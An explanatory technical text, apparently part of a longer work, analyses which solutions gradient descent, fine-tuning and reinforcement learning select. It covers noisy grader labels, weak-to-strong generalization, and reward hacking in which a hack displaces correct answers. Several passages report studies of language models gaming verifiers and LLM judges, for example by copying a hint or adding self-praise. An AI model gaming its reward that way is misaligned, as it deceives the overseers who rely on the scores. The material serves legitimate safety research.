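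Min and Vidal prove these figures for the two classifiers they construct by hand. They conjecture that training reaches these classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. The conjecture assumes tight clusters, plenty of data, a wide network and a very small random start, and p can't be too large or the gradients vanish almost everywhere. On real image datasets, their shallow networks with the modified units were also much more robust than ordinary ReLU networks. The fragility therefore depends on both gradient descent and the architecture, and changing the architecture may remove it.

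This fragility matters more for a learned reward model than for most classifiers. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then train a second model to produce answers that score highly. An ordinary user is unlikely to find by chance the one direction that fools a classifier, but the second model's training moves its outputs in whatever direction raises the score. If a single direction raises the score of almost every answer, the second model can gain reward without giving better answers. This could happen even if every human comparison was correct and the reward model passed every test on held-out comparisons. The theorems do not show that it happens in practice. They concern two-layer networks whose inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts, whereas a language model has to choose whole words, and no proof shows that any sequence of words would produce the harmful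 change.

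## What is learned when some of the labels are wrong?

A model can fit wrong labels exactly by memorizing the errors or, if they follow a pattern, by learning a rule that predicts them. Which it does depends on how many errors there are and how hard the pattern is to learn. Models often learn the intended rule first and fit the errors later, so the outcome also depends on how long training runs.

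### A grader with a blind spot

Suppose a linear classifier learns from a grader's marks, which are +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. One feature, of size 1, indicates whether the answer is correct. It matches the mark on all but m answers, where a confident tone fooled the grader. A second feature, of size B = 0.5, indicates what the grader would say and matches every mark. Its smaller size stands for the added difficulty of predicting the grader's mistakes as well as the truth. Each of the m misjudged answers also has a detail of size s = 10 that no other answer shares, which the classifier can use to memorize that answer's mark.

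As in the calculation for exceptions to a shortcut, multiply every input by its label, here the grader's mark. Let u be the weight on the truth, v the weight on the grader's verdict and p the weight on each private detail. The max-margin solution minimizes

u² + v² + mp²

subject to

u + Bv ≥ 1 on ordinary answers and −u + Bv + sp ≥ 1 on misjudged ones.

The truth counts negatively on a misjudged answer because it contradicts the mark. At the solution both constraints hold with equality. Let t = Bv be the part of an ordinary answer's score that comes from the grader feature, so that u = 1 − t. On a misjudged answer the two features together contribute 2t − 1. The private detail has to supply the missing 2(1 − t), which takes a weight of p = 2(1 − t)/s. The squared length of the weight vector is then

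(1 − t)²(1 + 4m/s²) + t²/B²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives

t = (1 + 4m/s²) / (1 + 4m/s² + 1/B²).

A new answer that would fool the grader contains no detail that the model memorized in training, so its score in favour of the truth is (1 − t) − t = 1 − 2t.

| Misjudged answers m | Grader feature's share t | Score for the truth on a new answer that would fool the grader |
|---|---|---|
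| 0 | 0.20 | +0.60 |
| 10 | 0.26 | +0.48 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.69 | −0.38 |

Using only the truth gives a squared length of 1 plus 0.04 for each misjudged answer, while using only the grader feature gives 4 regardless of the number of mistakes. The two are equal at 75 mistakes. With more mistakes, the classifier predicts the grader's judgment rather than the truth when they differ.

More data of the same kind eventually helped when the labels were correct, but here it does harm. If the grader misjudges 5 percent of answers, 1,000 answers contain 50 mistakes and the grader feature's share is 0.43, while 10,000 answers contain 500 mistakes and the share is 0.84. Easy memorization, which helped preserve the shortcut when the labels were correct, now helps the classifier keep relying on the truth despite the grader's mistakes. If the private details had size 2 instead of 10, three mistakes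 would be enough to raise the share to one half. With no private details at all, the only exact fit to the grader's marks uses the grader feature alone.

The feature sizes are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If the grader's verdict were a feature of size 0.1, the grader would have to make 2,475 mistakes for that feature's share to reach a half. If its size were larger than 1, as when "sounds confident" is much easier to detect than "is correct", it would dominate even if the grader made no mistakes.

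### Errors that no rule predicts

When errors are random, no feature indicates where they fall, so B = 0 and the share t is zero. The classifier puts a weight of 1 on the truth and memorizes each error with a weight of 2/s on that example's private detail. New examples do not have those details, so the classifier gets all of them right even though it has fitted every wrong label.

Random errors also leave the true answer as the best prediction of the label. With two classes, this holds as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. With more classes, it can hold at higher error rates. If 80 percent of the labels are wrong but spread evenly over 112 wrong options, the label still matches the true answer 20 percent of the time and each wrong option only 0.7 percent of the time. *SIMIT* (2026) cites a similar 2013 result that errors independent of the input leave the optimum unchanged up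 to substantial error rates.

Human labelling errors often depend on the input. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that much of the machine-learning literature treats these errors as uniform or purely random, although other fields have long found patterns in them. Some items are harder to classify than others, and some annotators are consistently less reliable.

Random and systematic label errors affect the gradients differently. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong at random, the mislabeled examples cancel a quarter of the push that the correctly labeled ones give the intended feature, and their pushes in other directions mostly cancel each other. Errors that follow a pattern all push in the same direction. In CIFAR experiments in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), networks tolerated a small proportion of systematic errors, but their accuracy collapsed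 at higher proportions, unlike with random errors.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared a grader's mistakes with random label errors at the same error rate. The grader was a linear classifier trained on some of the features that a language model computes internally for a set of science questions. The student classifier could use all the features, so it could imitate the grader perfectly. When trained on the grader's labels, it reproduced the grader's mistakes and was hardly more accurate. The student became far more accurate than its labels when the researchers instead used true labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the grader's error rate.

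They also fine-tuned language models on sets of labels that had the same error rate but different patterns of error. When the errors were on the longest questions, the model learned them quickly. When the errors were random, the model's accuracy often kept improving throughout training. The average accuracy of a set of labels is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will learn from them.

### Which labels training fits first

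Networks often learn correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40 percent of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many mislabeled photos, but later it memorized the wrong labels.

A linear model does the same, and we can calculate its path for a training set of 1,000 examples, 200 of which, chosen at random, have wrong labels. Each example has the intended feature, of size 1, and a detail of size 10 that no other example shares. The weights start at zero and follow gradient flow on the average exponential loss.

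1. At the start every example has the same influence. On the intended feature, 800 examples push one way and 200 the other, which raises its weight at a rate of 0.6. Each private detail gets a push from one example only, which adds 0.1 per unit of time to that example's score. Measured against its wrong label, the score of a wrongly labelled example therefore changes at a rate of −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, so the model moves towards the true answer.

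2. As the scores of the correctly labelled examples rise, their gradients shrink, while those of the wrongly labelled examples grow. The score of a wrongly labelled example reaches its lowest value, −0.31, at about time 1.9.

3. At about time 7.3 that score turns positive, and the model has memorized the wrong labels. Until then it gave the true answer on all 1,000 examples.

Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for two overlapping clouds of points in many dimensions, with a fraction Δ of the labels replaced by coin flips. If the clouds are tight enough and the number of dimensions is between (1 − Δ/2)n and n, where n is the number of examples, then with high probability gradient descent first aligns with the correct boundary and predicts the true label for more of the wrongly labelled examples than it did at the start. In the limit it memorizes every wrong label. The model has slightly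 fewer dimensions than examples, so memorization does not need a hugely overparameterized network.

A model can also learn systematic errors late in training. In the grader example with 1,000 answers and 200 mistakes, the truth initially adds 0.6 per unit of time to an ordinary answer's score, while the grader feature adds only 0.25. The score of a new answer that would fool the grader therefore favours the truth at first. In the limit, it falls to −0.38 (see the table), which favours the grader's answer. Designers often stop training early for this reason.

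This order does not always hold. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They replaced some of the answers with random wrong ones and computed each gradient from the full training set. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. This happened with Adam, AdamW and Muon, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong. Liu and Lu's explanation is that the gradient at the start lowers the loss more per example on the small group of wrong answers. They argue that this effect weakens or disappears with small batches, because each batch contains different errors and pushes the network in a different direction.

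The task probably matters as much as the batches. These networks fit all their training answers long before they do well on new sums, so at first they have no rule that favours the correct answers and must memorize right and wrong ones alike. That removes the usual advantage of correct labels, but it doesn't explain why the wrong ones are ahead.

Liu and Lu report the same order for handwritten digits, but their evidence is weak. With 5 percent of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87 percent of the wrong labels and 2.86 percent of the correct ones after the first pass through the data. Random guessing among the ten digits would match about 10 percent. After the second pass, the network matched 6.47 percent of the wrong labels and 46.29 percent of the correct ones, which is the usual order.

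### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

People may soon have to grade work that they cannot fully judge. To study this in advance, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human grader with a small language model and trained a larger one on its labels. Their strongest student was GPT-4, a model long since surpassed, but the design is still standard. They trained a small supervisor on true labels, had it label new examples and fine-tuned the large student on those labels. For comparison they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered:

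(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student that reaches the ceiling scores 1. EleutherAI, a research group that ran similar experiments, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including the supervisor's flaws, scores 0. Such a student has learned the supervisor's rule, which is different from memorizing individual labels.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a much smaller 2019 model. In reward modelling, the task closest to the grader example, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions helped on some tasks but not all. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered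 on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs. Memorizing individual labels cannot explain the fall, because no example had come up twice. Stopping when accuracy peaked, which requires true labels, would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 in reward modelling.

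Yet larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find the errors of smaller models hard to fit, at least with limited data. If so, the encouraging results depend on the errors being hard to learn, which corresponds to a small B in the grader example. To test the opposite extreme, they added a sentence stating the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by reading it. Average recovery fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent. They warn that future models may know human behaviour well enough to predict human graders easily, in which case experiments with small models as graders would be too optimistic.

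Later language models can also take on a supervisor's errors. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on solutions to school mathematics problems written by the smaller Llama 3 8B. The larger model recovered 7.19 percent of the gap. When they kept only the problems on which the small model gave consistent answers across ten attempts, it recovered 98.56 percent. The whole gap was under six percentage points, so the gain in accuracy was smaller than those figures suggest, from 75.20 to 80.28 percent. The filter also removed many of the harder problems, which by itself should have lowered accuracy, so the wrong solutions were probably what had limited the larger model.

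*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives a theory of how a student model can correct its supervisor's errors and then lose those corrections. Inputs contain easy features, hard features or both, plus noise. The supervisor is linear and cannot use the hard features, because they appear with either sign and cancel out. It correctly labels inputs that have an easy feature and is at chance on the rest. The student is a two-layer ReLU network that can use both kinds of feature.

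The student can correct the supervisor's errors because some inputs have both kinds of feature. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly using the easy feature, and the student can learn the hard feature from them. In a simulation by Oh and colleagues, 40 percent of inputs had only easy features, 30 percent had only hard ones and 30 percent had both. The supervisor labeled about half of the hard-only inputs correctly, so about three quarters of all inputs with a hard feature had correct labels. Oh and colleagues also prove that, with abundant data, the student reaches a point early in training where it predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor got wrong, and of nearly all new ones.

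With 20,000 examples and a supervisor that was 85.1 percent accurate, the simulated student did reach nearly perfect accuracy, but its accuracy on new data fell as it went on to fit the wrong labels. In similar runs, it often ended near or below the supervisor's accuracy. Their explanation is that the correctly labelled examples stop producing gradients once the student fits them well, so the wrongly labelled ones dominate the updates and undo part of what it has learned. This matches the linear example, but they have not proved it for their network.

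### Which errors a student inherits

A student can fail to reproduce an error because it cannot represent it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for linear students and the squared loss. Write the supervisor's output as the truth plus an error. A student that finds the best fit within a limited set of functions then has an average squared error of

(the part of the truth that it cannot represent) + (the part of the supervisor's error that it can).

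The student does better than its supervisor if the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than the part of the truth that it misses. In one example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers arise, for instance, if the supervisor's error has components of 4 and 1 in two directions, and the part of the truth that the student misses adds 2 to its own error. If the student can represent only one of the two directions, it inherits either the 1, for a total of 3, or the 4, for a total of 6.

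The choice of supervisor can thus depend on the student. In simulations by Li and Cai, the correlation between supervisors' rankings by accuracy and by usefulness to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, but only 0.34 when errors were structured. They also prove that identifying the better supervisor requires some true labels in general, because the better one can differ between two situations with identical inputs and supervisor outputs.

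A large network can represent nearly any error on its training data, so this kind of filter removes little if training runs to an exact fit. But the results also cover gradient descent from zero that stops after a fixed number of steps, where the filter depends on time. Suppose each step removes a tenth of the remaining mismatch in one direction and a thousandth in another. After 50 steps, the student has learned 99.5 percent of the supervisor's signal in the fast direction and 4.9 percent in the slow one. After 5,000 steps, it has learned more than 99 percent of both. Stopping after 50 steps works well if the truth lies in the fast direction and the errors in the slow one, but no stopping time separates them if the errors lie in the fast direction too.

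When label errors match mistakes the student would make anyway, nothing opposes them. *SIMIT* makes this point about models trained on model-generated labels. Two sources with the same error rate can have different effects, because errors that match the model's own reinforce them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two language models' mistakes overlap beyond the chance overlap expected from their accuracies. Across 12 pairs of supervisor and student, the student gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. This correlation doesn't prove that shared mistakes cause the smaller gains. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which is a problem for plans to use one strong model to grade another.

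### When an exact fit does harm

Memorizing random errors is harmless only if the details used to memorize them do not appear in new examples. Suppose these details are noise vectors of length s in d dimensions. Memorizing m errors adds m nearly perpendicular vectors of length 2/s to the weights, and their sum has length of about 2√m/s. The noise in a new example shifts its score by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2√(m/d), while the intended feature contributes 1. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 errors, the standard deviation is 0.2, and almost no new examples get the wrong sign. With 2,500 errors, it is 1, and about 16 percent do. This last estimate is rough because it ignores the corrections that the other training examples would need with that many errors.

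The amount of data also matters. Oh and colleagues prove that when data are so scarce that their student fits mainly by memorizing noise, fitting the supervisor's labels exactly can be good or bad, depending on whether the number of examples is above or below a threshold. In the simulation, a student with 75 examples fitted all its labels and did no better than its supervisor. With 2,000 examples, it learned enough of the hard features to outperform the supervisor despite memorizing wrong labels. With 20,000, as described earlier, long training removed that advantage.

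A test for the same pattern used modified images of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 images, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so this rise and fall is at most weak evidence of the pattern.

In linear regression, a student gains little by exactly fitting a linear supervisor's outputs. If it has at least as many independent examples as weights, it copies the supervisor exactly. If it has fewer, gradient descent from zero keeps only the part of the supervisor's weight vector that lies in the span of the training inputs, which discards some of the true signal along with some of the supervisor's error. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that when both models use an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the student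 can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too weak. Even then, a student with more weights than examples needs a penalty above a certain threshold, and in some settings no penalty is enough.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much a student can gain over its supervisor in classification, without assuming a linear model. The student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their average disagreement, so a student that agrees with its supervisor everywhere gains nothing. But this average is over all inputs, and an exact fit guarantees agreement only on the training examples. A student that fits the supervisor's mistakes exactly can therefore still be right where the supervisor is wrong on new inputs, provided it memorized those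 mistakes rather than learning a rule that reproduces them.

Even a network whose answers are mostly wrong may contain the intended rule. In the addition task of Liu and Lu, networks that fitted training sets with 80 percent wrong answers did badly on new sums. The correct rule for this task uses periodic patterns, so the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights. Accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. In a small transformer trained with some wrong answers, a similar filter raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8 to 87.8 percent, and the model reproduced only 36.8 percent of the wrong training answers, down from 100 percent. The filter relies on prior knowledge of what the rule looks like inside such a network. When the researchers instead selected whole hidden units by a general measure of their strength, the improvement was much smaller.

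## Which solution do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning select when several earn full reward?

When several answers earn full reward, reinforcement learning selects among those the starting model already gives with some probability. In the simplest case, ordinary policy gradient trains the model to give only the answer that started out slightly more probable, whether that answer is correct or a hack. Another version of the algorithm keeps the initial ratio between the probabilities of the correct answer and the hack.

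### Where the theory applies to language models

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers usually train on most of this text only about once. The loss never reaches zero, because the same words can have different continuations and no model can give each of them a probability of 1. The theorems about zero-loss solutions therefore do not apply directly to pretraining.

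Later stages of training come closer to the zero-loss setting than pretraining does. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model on a much smaller set of example answers, sometimes for several passes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a grader scores them. Once every answer the model generates earns full reward, the gradient vanishes, as it does at zero loss.

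Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both start from weights that already encode a great deal. In linear models, the influence of the starting weights is permanent in regression and sometimes lasts a very long time in classification, so a fine-tuned model is likely to keep much of what it had before.

If 60 percent of the example answers to a prompt are of one kind, the supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives that kind 60 percent of the time. The data therefore determine the proportions on the training prompts, and the implicit bias matters mainly for other prompts. In reinforcement learning, when two answers earn equal reward, the reward does not determine their proportions, so the implicit bias matters even on the training prompts.

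### Three answers, two of them rewarded

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. A correct answer G and a hack H both earn a reward of 1, and a failure N earns 0. The model has one adjustable score θ for each answer, called a logit, and gives answer i with probability

pᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / (e^(θ_G) + e^(θ_H) + e^(θ_N)).

This formula is called the softmax. The acceptance probability is p = p_G + p_H, which is also the average reward. The hack's share of accepted answers is q = p_H/p.

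Policy gradient changes the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Raising one logit takes probability from all the other answers in proportion, so the derivative of p with respect to θᵢ is pᵢ(rᵢ − p), where rᵢ is the answer's reward. With very small steps, the logits therefore change at the rates

- correct answer: p_G(1 − p)
- hack: p_H(1 − p)
- failure: −p(1 − p).

The log-odds of the hack against the correct answer, log(p_H/p_G), are simply θ_H − θ_G. They change at the rate

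(1 − p)(p_H − p_G) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

The hack's share grows if it starts above one half and shrinks if it starts below. An exact tie would persist, but any small disturbance would end it. Training samples the more likely answer more often, and each sample raises that answer's logit. Similarly, in diagonal networks, weights that are already larger grow faster.

The lead grows until one answer has everything. The hack's logit grows p_H/p_G times as fast as the correct answer's, and this ratio equals e^(θ_H − θ_G). It follows that

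e^(−θ_G) − e^(−θ_H)

never changes during training. Call this constant C, and suppose the hack starts ahead, so that C is positive. Then e^(−θ_G) always exceeds C, which means θ_G can never rise above log(1/C). The three rates add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is also constant. As acceptance approaches 1, the failure's logit falls without limit, and since θ_G is bounded, θ_H must rise without limit. The hack's share goes to 1. If the correct answer starts ahead, the same argument gives it everything.

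One accepted answer displaces the other slowly. After a long time t, the probability of a failure is about 1/(2t), while the probability of the losing answer shrinks only like 1/√t. The table shows training that starts from a failure probability of 0.5, with the accepted answers split 60 to 40 in favor of one or the other.

| Acceptance p | Hack's share, starting at 0.6 | Probability of the correct answer in that run | Hack's share, starting at 0.4 |
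|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.999986 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the run that ends with the hack, the model at first gives more correct answers because it fails less often. Correctness peaks at about 28 percent, then falls while the reward continues to rise. Most of this decline happens during the last few points of reward, and a model stopped at 90 percent acceptance would still be better than the starting model.

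### An update that keeps the initial ratio

Natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the answers' probabilities, rather than by how much it changes the parameters. In the three-answer example, each probability then changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − p).

Dividing by pᵢ gives the proportional growth rate, which is 1 − p for both the correct answer and the hack, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.4, 0.6 and 0 by the end of training. In ordinary policy gradient, the growth of each logit has an extra factor of pᵢ because likelier answers are sampled more often. Natural policy gradient cancels this factor.

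Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version for problems with many situations and sequences of decisions. Their limit is the optimal policy closest to the starting one. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses its actions or answers, and the distance here is an average of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

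KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

over the situations that the policy encounters. The theorem assumes that the probabilities in each situation can change independently of those in every other. A language model's answers share their weights, so it does not have this freedom.

A short calculation shows why the closest policy keeps the ratio. Let π₀ be the starting policy and S the set of accepted answers. For any policy π that gives only accepted answers,

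KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π₀ restricted to S) − log π₀(S).

The last term does not depend on π, so the minimum is at π₀ restricted to S, the starting policy with the failures removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. In the example, this policy's divergence from π₀ is log 2, or 0.69. A policy that always hacks has a divergence of 1.20, and one that is always correct has a divergence of 1.61.

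Developers often add an explicit penalty to the reward for KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, which has a similar effect. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β), so two answers with equal rewards again keep their starting ratio. For β = 0.05, the odds of the failure against either accepted answer fall by a factor of about 485 million, while the ratio of the correct answer to the hack stays at 40 to 60.

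### Does reinforcement learning stay as close as it can?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that ordinary policy gradient, without any penalty, also finds the full-reward policy closest to the start in KL divergence. If this were true in general, reinforcement learning would never amplify a hack relative to an equally rewarded correct answer. The three-answer example contradicts it, since ordinary policy gradient ends at a divergence of 1.20 even though another full-reward policy has a divergence of 0.69.

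The disagreement comes from the theorem's conditions. Shenfeld and colleagues describe training as repeatedly filtering the current policy to keep only the accepted answers, then fitting the model to the filtered distribution. The theorem assumes that this fit is exact. In the three-answer example, an exact fit would reach the goal in one round and preserve the ratio. Real policy gradient moves only slightly towards the filtered distribution before filtering again. Each small move favours the likelier answer, and the next round uses the shifted ratio as its target.

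A second version of the theorem allows inexact fits if the errors have a finite sum. In the example, with a fixed step size, the error at each step is about 1 − p, which shrinks like 1/t, so the sum grows without limit. Even a finite sum would not guarantee that the ratio stays the same, because one inexact step can shift it and later exact steps would not shift it back.

Two further conditions can both hold only if no answer ever fails: every policy in the family must give every answer some probability, and some policy in the family must earn full reward. Allowing policies that the family approaches but does not contain would remove this conflict, but not the problem with small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the geometric condition in their proof, and they present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

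Their experimental evidence for the tendency is better than the proof. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did. To find out why, they trained a small network on images of digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it on a task where any digit of the required parity counted as correct, so many different policies were equally good. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Changes in the weights explained between 34 and 58 percent, depending on the measure. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in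 forgetting.

In the digit task, the fully correct policy closest to the starting policy can be calculated. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from it forgot less than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning ended nearer to the start than training on arbitrary correct labels did, but not as near as a fully correct policy could be, as one would expect from the three-answer example.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in models of up to 8 billion parameters, measuring forgetting on tasks that included two safety benchmarks. Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference. The advantage came from training the model on its own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model was not enough, but generating new answers at the start of each pass greatly reduced forgetting.

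Reinforcement learning does not always preserve more of the old behaviour than supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also simulated policies as distributions with one or two bell-shaped peaks and trained them towards a new target. With one peak, the reinforcement learning version lost more of its overlap with the old behaviour than the supervised version, 0.70 against 0.64. With two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, the reinforcement learning version moved the new-task peak and left the other almost unchanged, while the supervised version lost 0.12 of its overlap. They argue that the two-peak case is closer to a language model.

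None of these experiments tests whether training preserves the starting model's ratio of correct answers to hacks. A model can stay close to the starting model overall and still shift a lot between two answers on the training task. Staying close also helps only if most of the starting model's answers that earn full reward are the intended ones.

### When answers share weights

The threshold of one half depends on each answer having its own logit. In a neural network, raising the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of many others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the growth condition for this general case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, decides whether an answer passes. The derivation assumes that the check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

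Let s_G be the gradient of log p_G with respect to all the model's weights, that is, the direction that raises the total probability of correct answers fastest in proportion. Define s_H and s_N in the same way for hacks and rejected answers. Under gradient flow, the log-odds of hacks against correct answers change at the rate

p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

Moya and colleagues call the second term in the brackets hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with the hack's share because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how often they occur. The first term, leakage from correctness to hacking, is positive if the change in weights that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. In the three-answer example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the factor is again 2q − 1.

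A small change to the example shows how far the threshold can move. Suppose the correct answer's logit is w₁ and the hack's is Bw₂, where B is the size of the feature that the hack relies on, and the failure's logit is fixed at zero. The leakage is still −1, but the hack bias is now q(1 + B²), so the hack's share grows if

q > 1/(1 + B²).

For B = 3 the threshold is 0.1, so a hack that makes up 15 percent of the accepted answers at the start would eventually take over. For B = 0.5 the threshold is 0.8, so the correct answer would eventually take over even if the hack started with 75 percent of the accepted answers. The same quantity appeared in linear regression, where a shortcut of size s supplied s²/(1 + s²) of the prediction.

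Leakage can also remove the threshold. Suppose B = 3 measures how confident the hack sounds, and the correct answer sounds fairly confident too, scoring 1 on the same feature. Rewarding correct answers now raises the weight on confidence, which helps the hack more than the correct answer. The leakage becomes +1 and the hack bias becomes 5q, so the hack's share grows from any starting point.

Correct answers can become more common even as the share of hacks among accepted answers grows, because more answers are being accepted overall. Correctness falls only when the shift towards hacks outweighs this gain. Moya and colleagues show this in a contextual bandit, a simple task in which each decision earns its reward immediately. When hacks made up 10 percent of the accepted answers at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30 percent, correctness improved and then declined, and at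 50 percent it declined throughout. The hack's share grew from 30 percent, so the threshold for growth in this task was below one half.

They then tested a language model with half a billion parameters on a task that required replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent rejected answers, then applied 20 rounds of GRPO, a form of policy gradient that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. On test prompts, 99.4 percent of the final model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

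This is unusually direct evidence, because correct answers and hacks earned the same reward and were equally common in the fine-tuning data, yet hacks ended up as about 98 percent of the accepted answers. But the design favoured the hack, since copying a hint is much easier than applying rules to every digit, and every prompt supplied the hint. Training might well have favoured correct answers if the hack had been harder to produce than they were. The growth condition also applies only at a given moment, because the three directions change as the weights do, so growth now does not guarantee growth later. Nor can the condition be used to identify hacks in practice, since calculating it requires knowing which accepted answers are correct.

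### When the hack earns more

Real reward flaws often give the hack a higher score than an honest answer. The starting probabilities then no longer determine which answer wins, but they still affect how long it takes. Suppose every answer is correct and earns 1, but a correct answer that praises itself earns 1.5. With separate logits and no failures, the probability h of self-praise grows at the rate h²(1 − h)². It takes about 108 units of time to reach one half from 1 percent, and about 1,013 from 0.1 percent, but the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes only 27 units in both cases. We should therefore expect a hack that begins as a rare behaviour to stay rare for a long time and then become common quickly.

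Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced such surges on purpose. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model using GRPO, with another language model as the judge, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

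The timing of hacking depended on how the feature related to good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues divided the odds of the feature among successful answers by its odds among unsuccessful ones. For self-praise, this ratio was just over 0.5 on both datasets, and hacking began after 460 and 478 steps. For blessings on the health dataset, it was 1.02, and hacking began after 68 steps. Reinforcing good answers also reinforces whatever usually accompanies them, an effect that resembles leakage in Moya and colleagues' formula.

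After that, the model seemed to exploit features faster when it could produce them more easily. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of attempts for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66 percent for the format. The three easy features spread quickly once hacking began. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The claim about ease therefore rests on one slow feature, and the pattern in the starting times rests on six runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two settings without hacking, the feature was too rare for training to find in the time available.

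### Training on states the model creates

Reinforcement learning can also depart from the supervised results in a linear model. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) study a controller that must bring a system to rest. At each step the system's state x becomes Ax + Bu, where u is the control and A describes how the state changes without it. The controller sets u = Kx, and training adjusts the matrix K, starting from zero. The cost is the squared length of the state, summed over the steps of a run. If all the training runs start from a few states, many controllers have the lowest possible cost on those runs but behave differently from one another when started from other states.

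In linear regression, the gradient combines only the training inputs. Here it combines every state the system visits during a run, and some of those states may lie in directions that the starting states don't cover.

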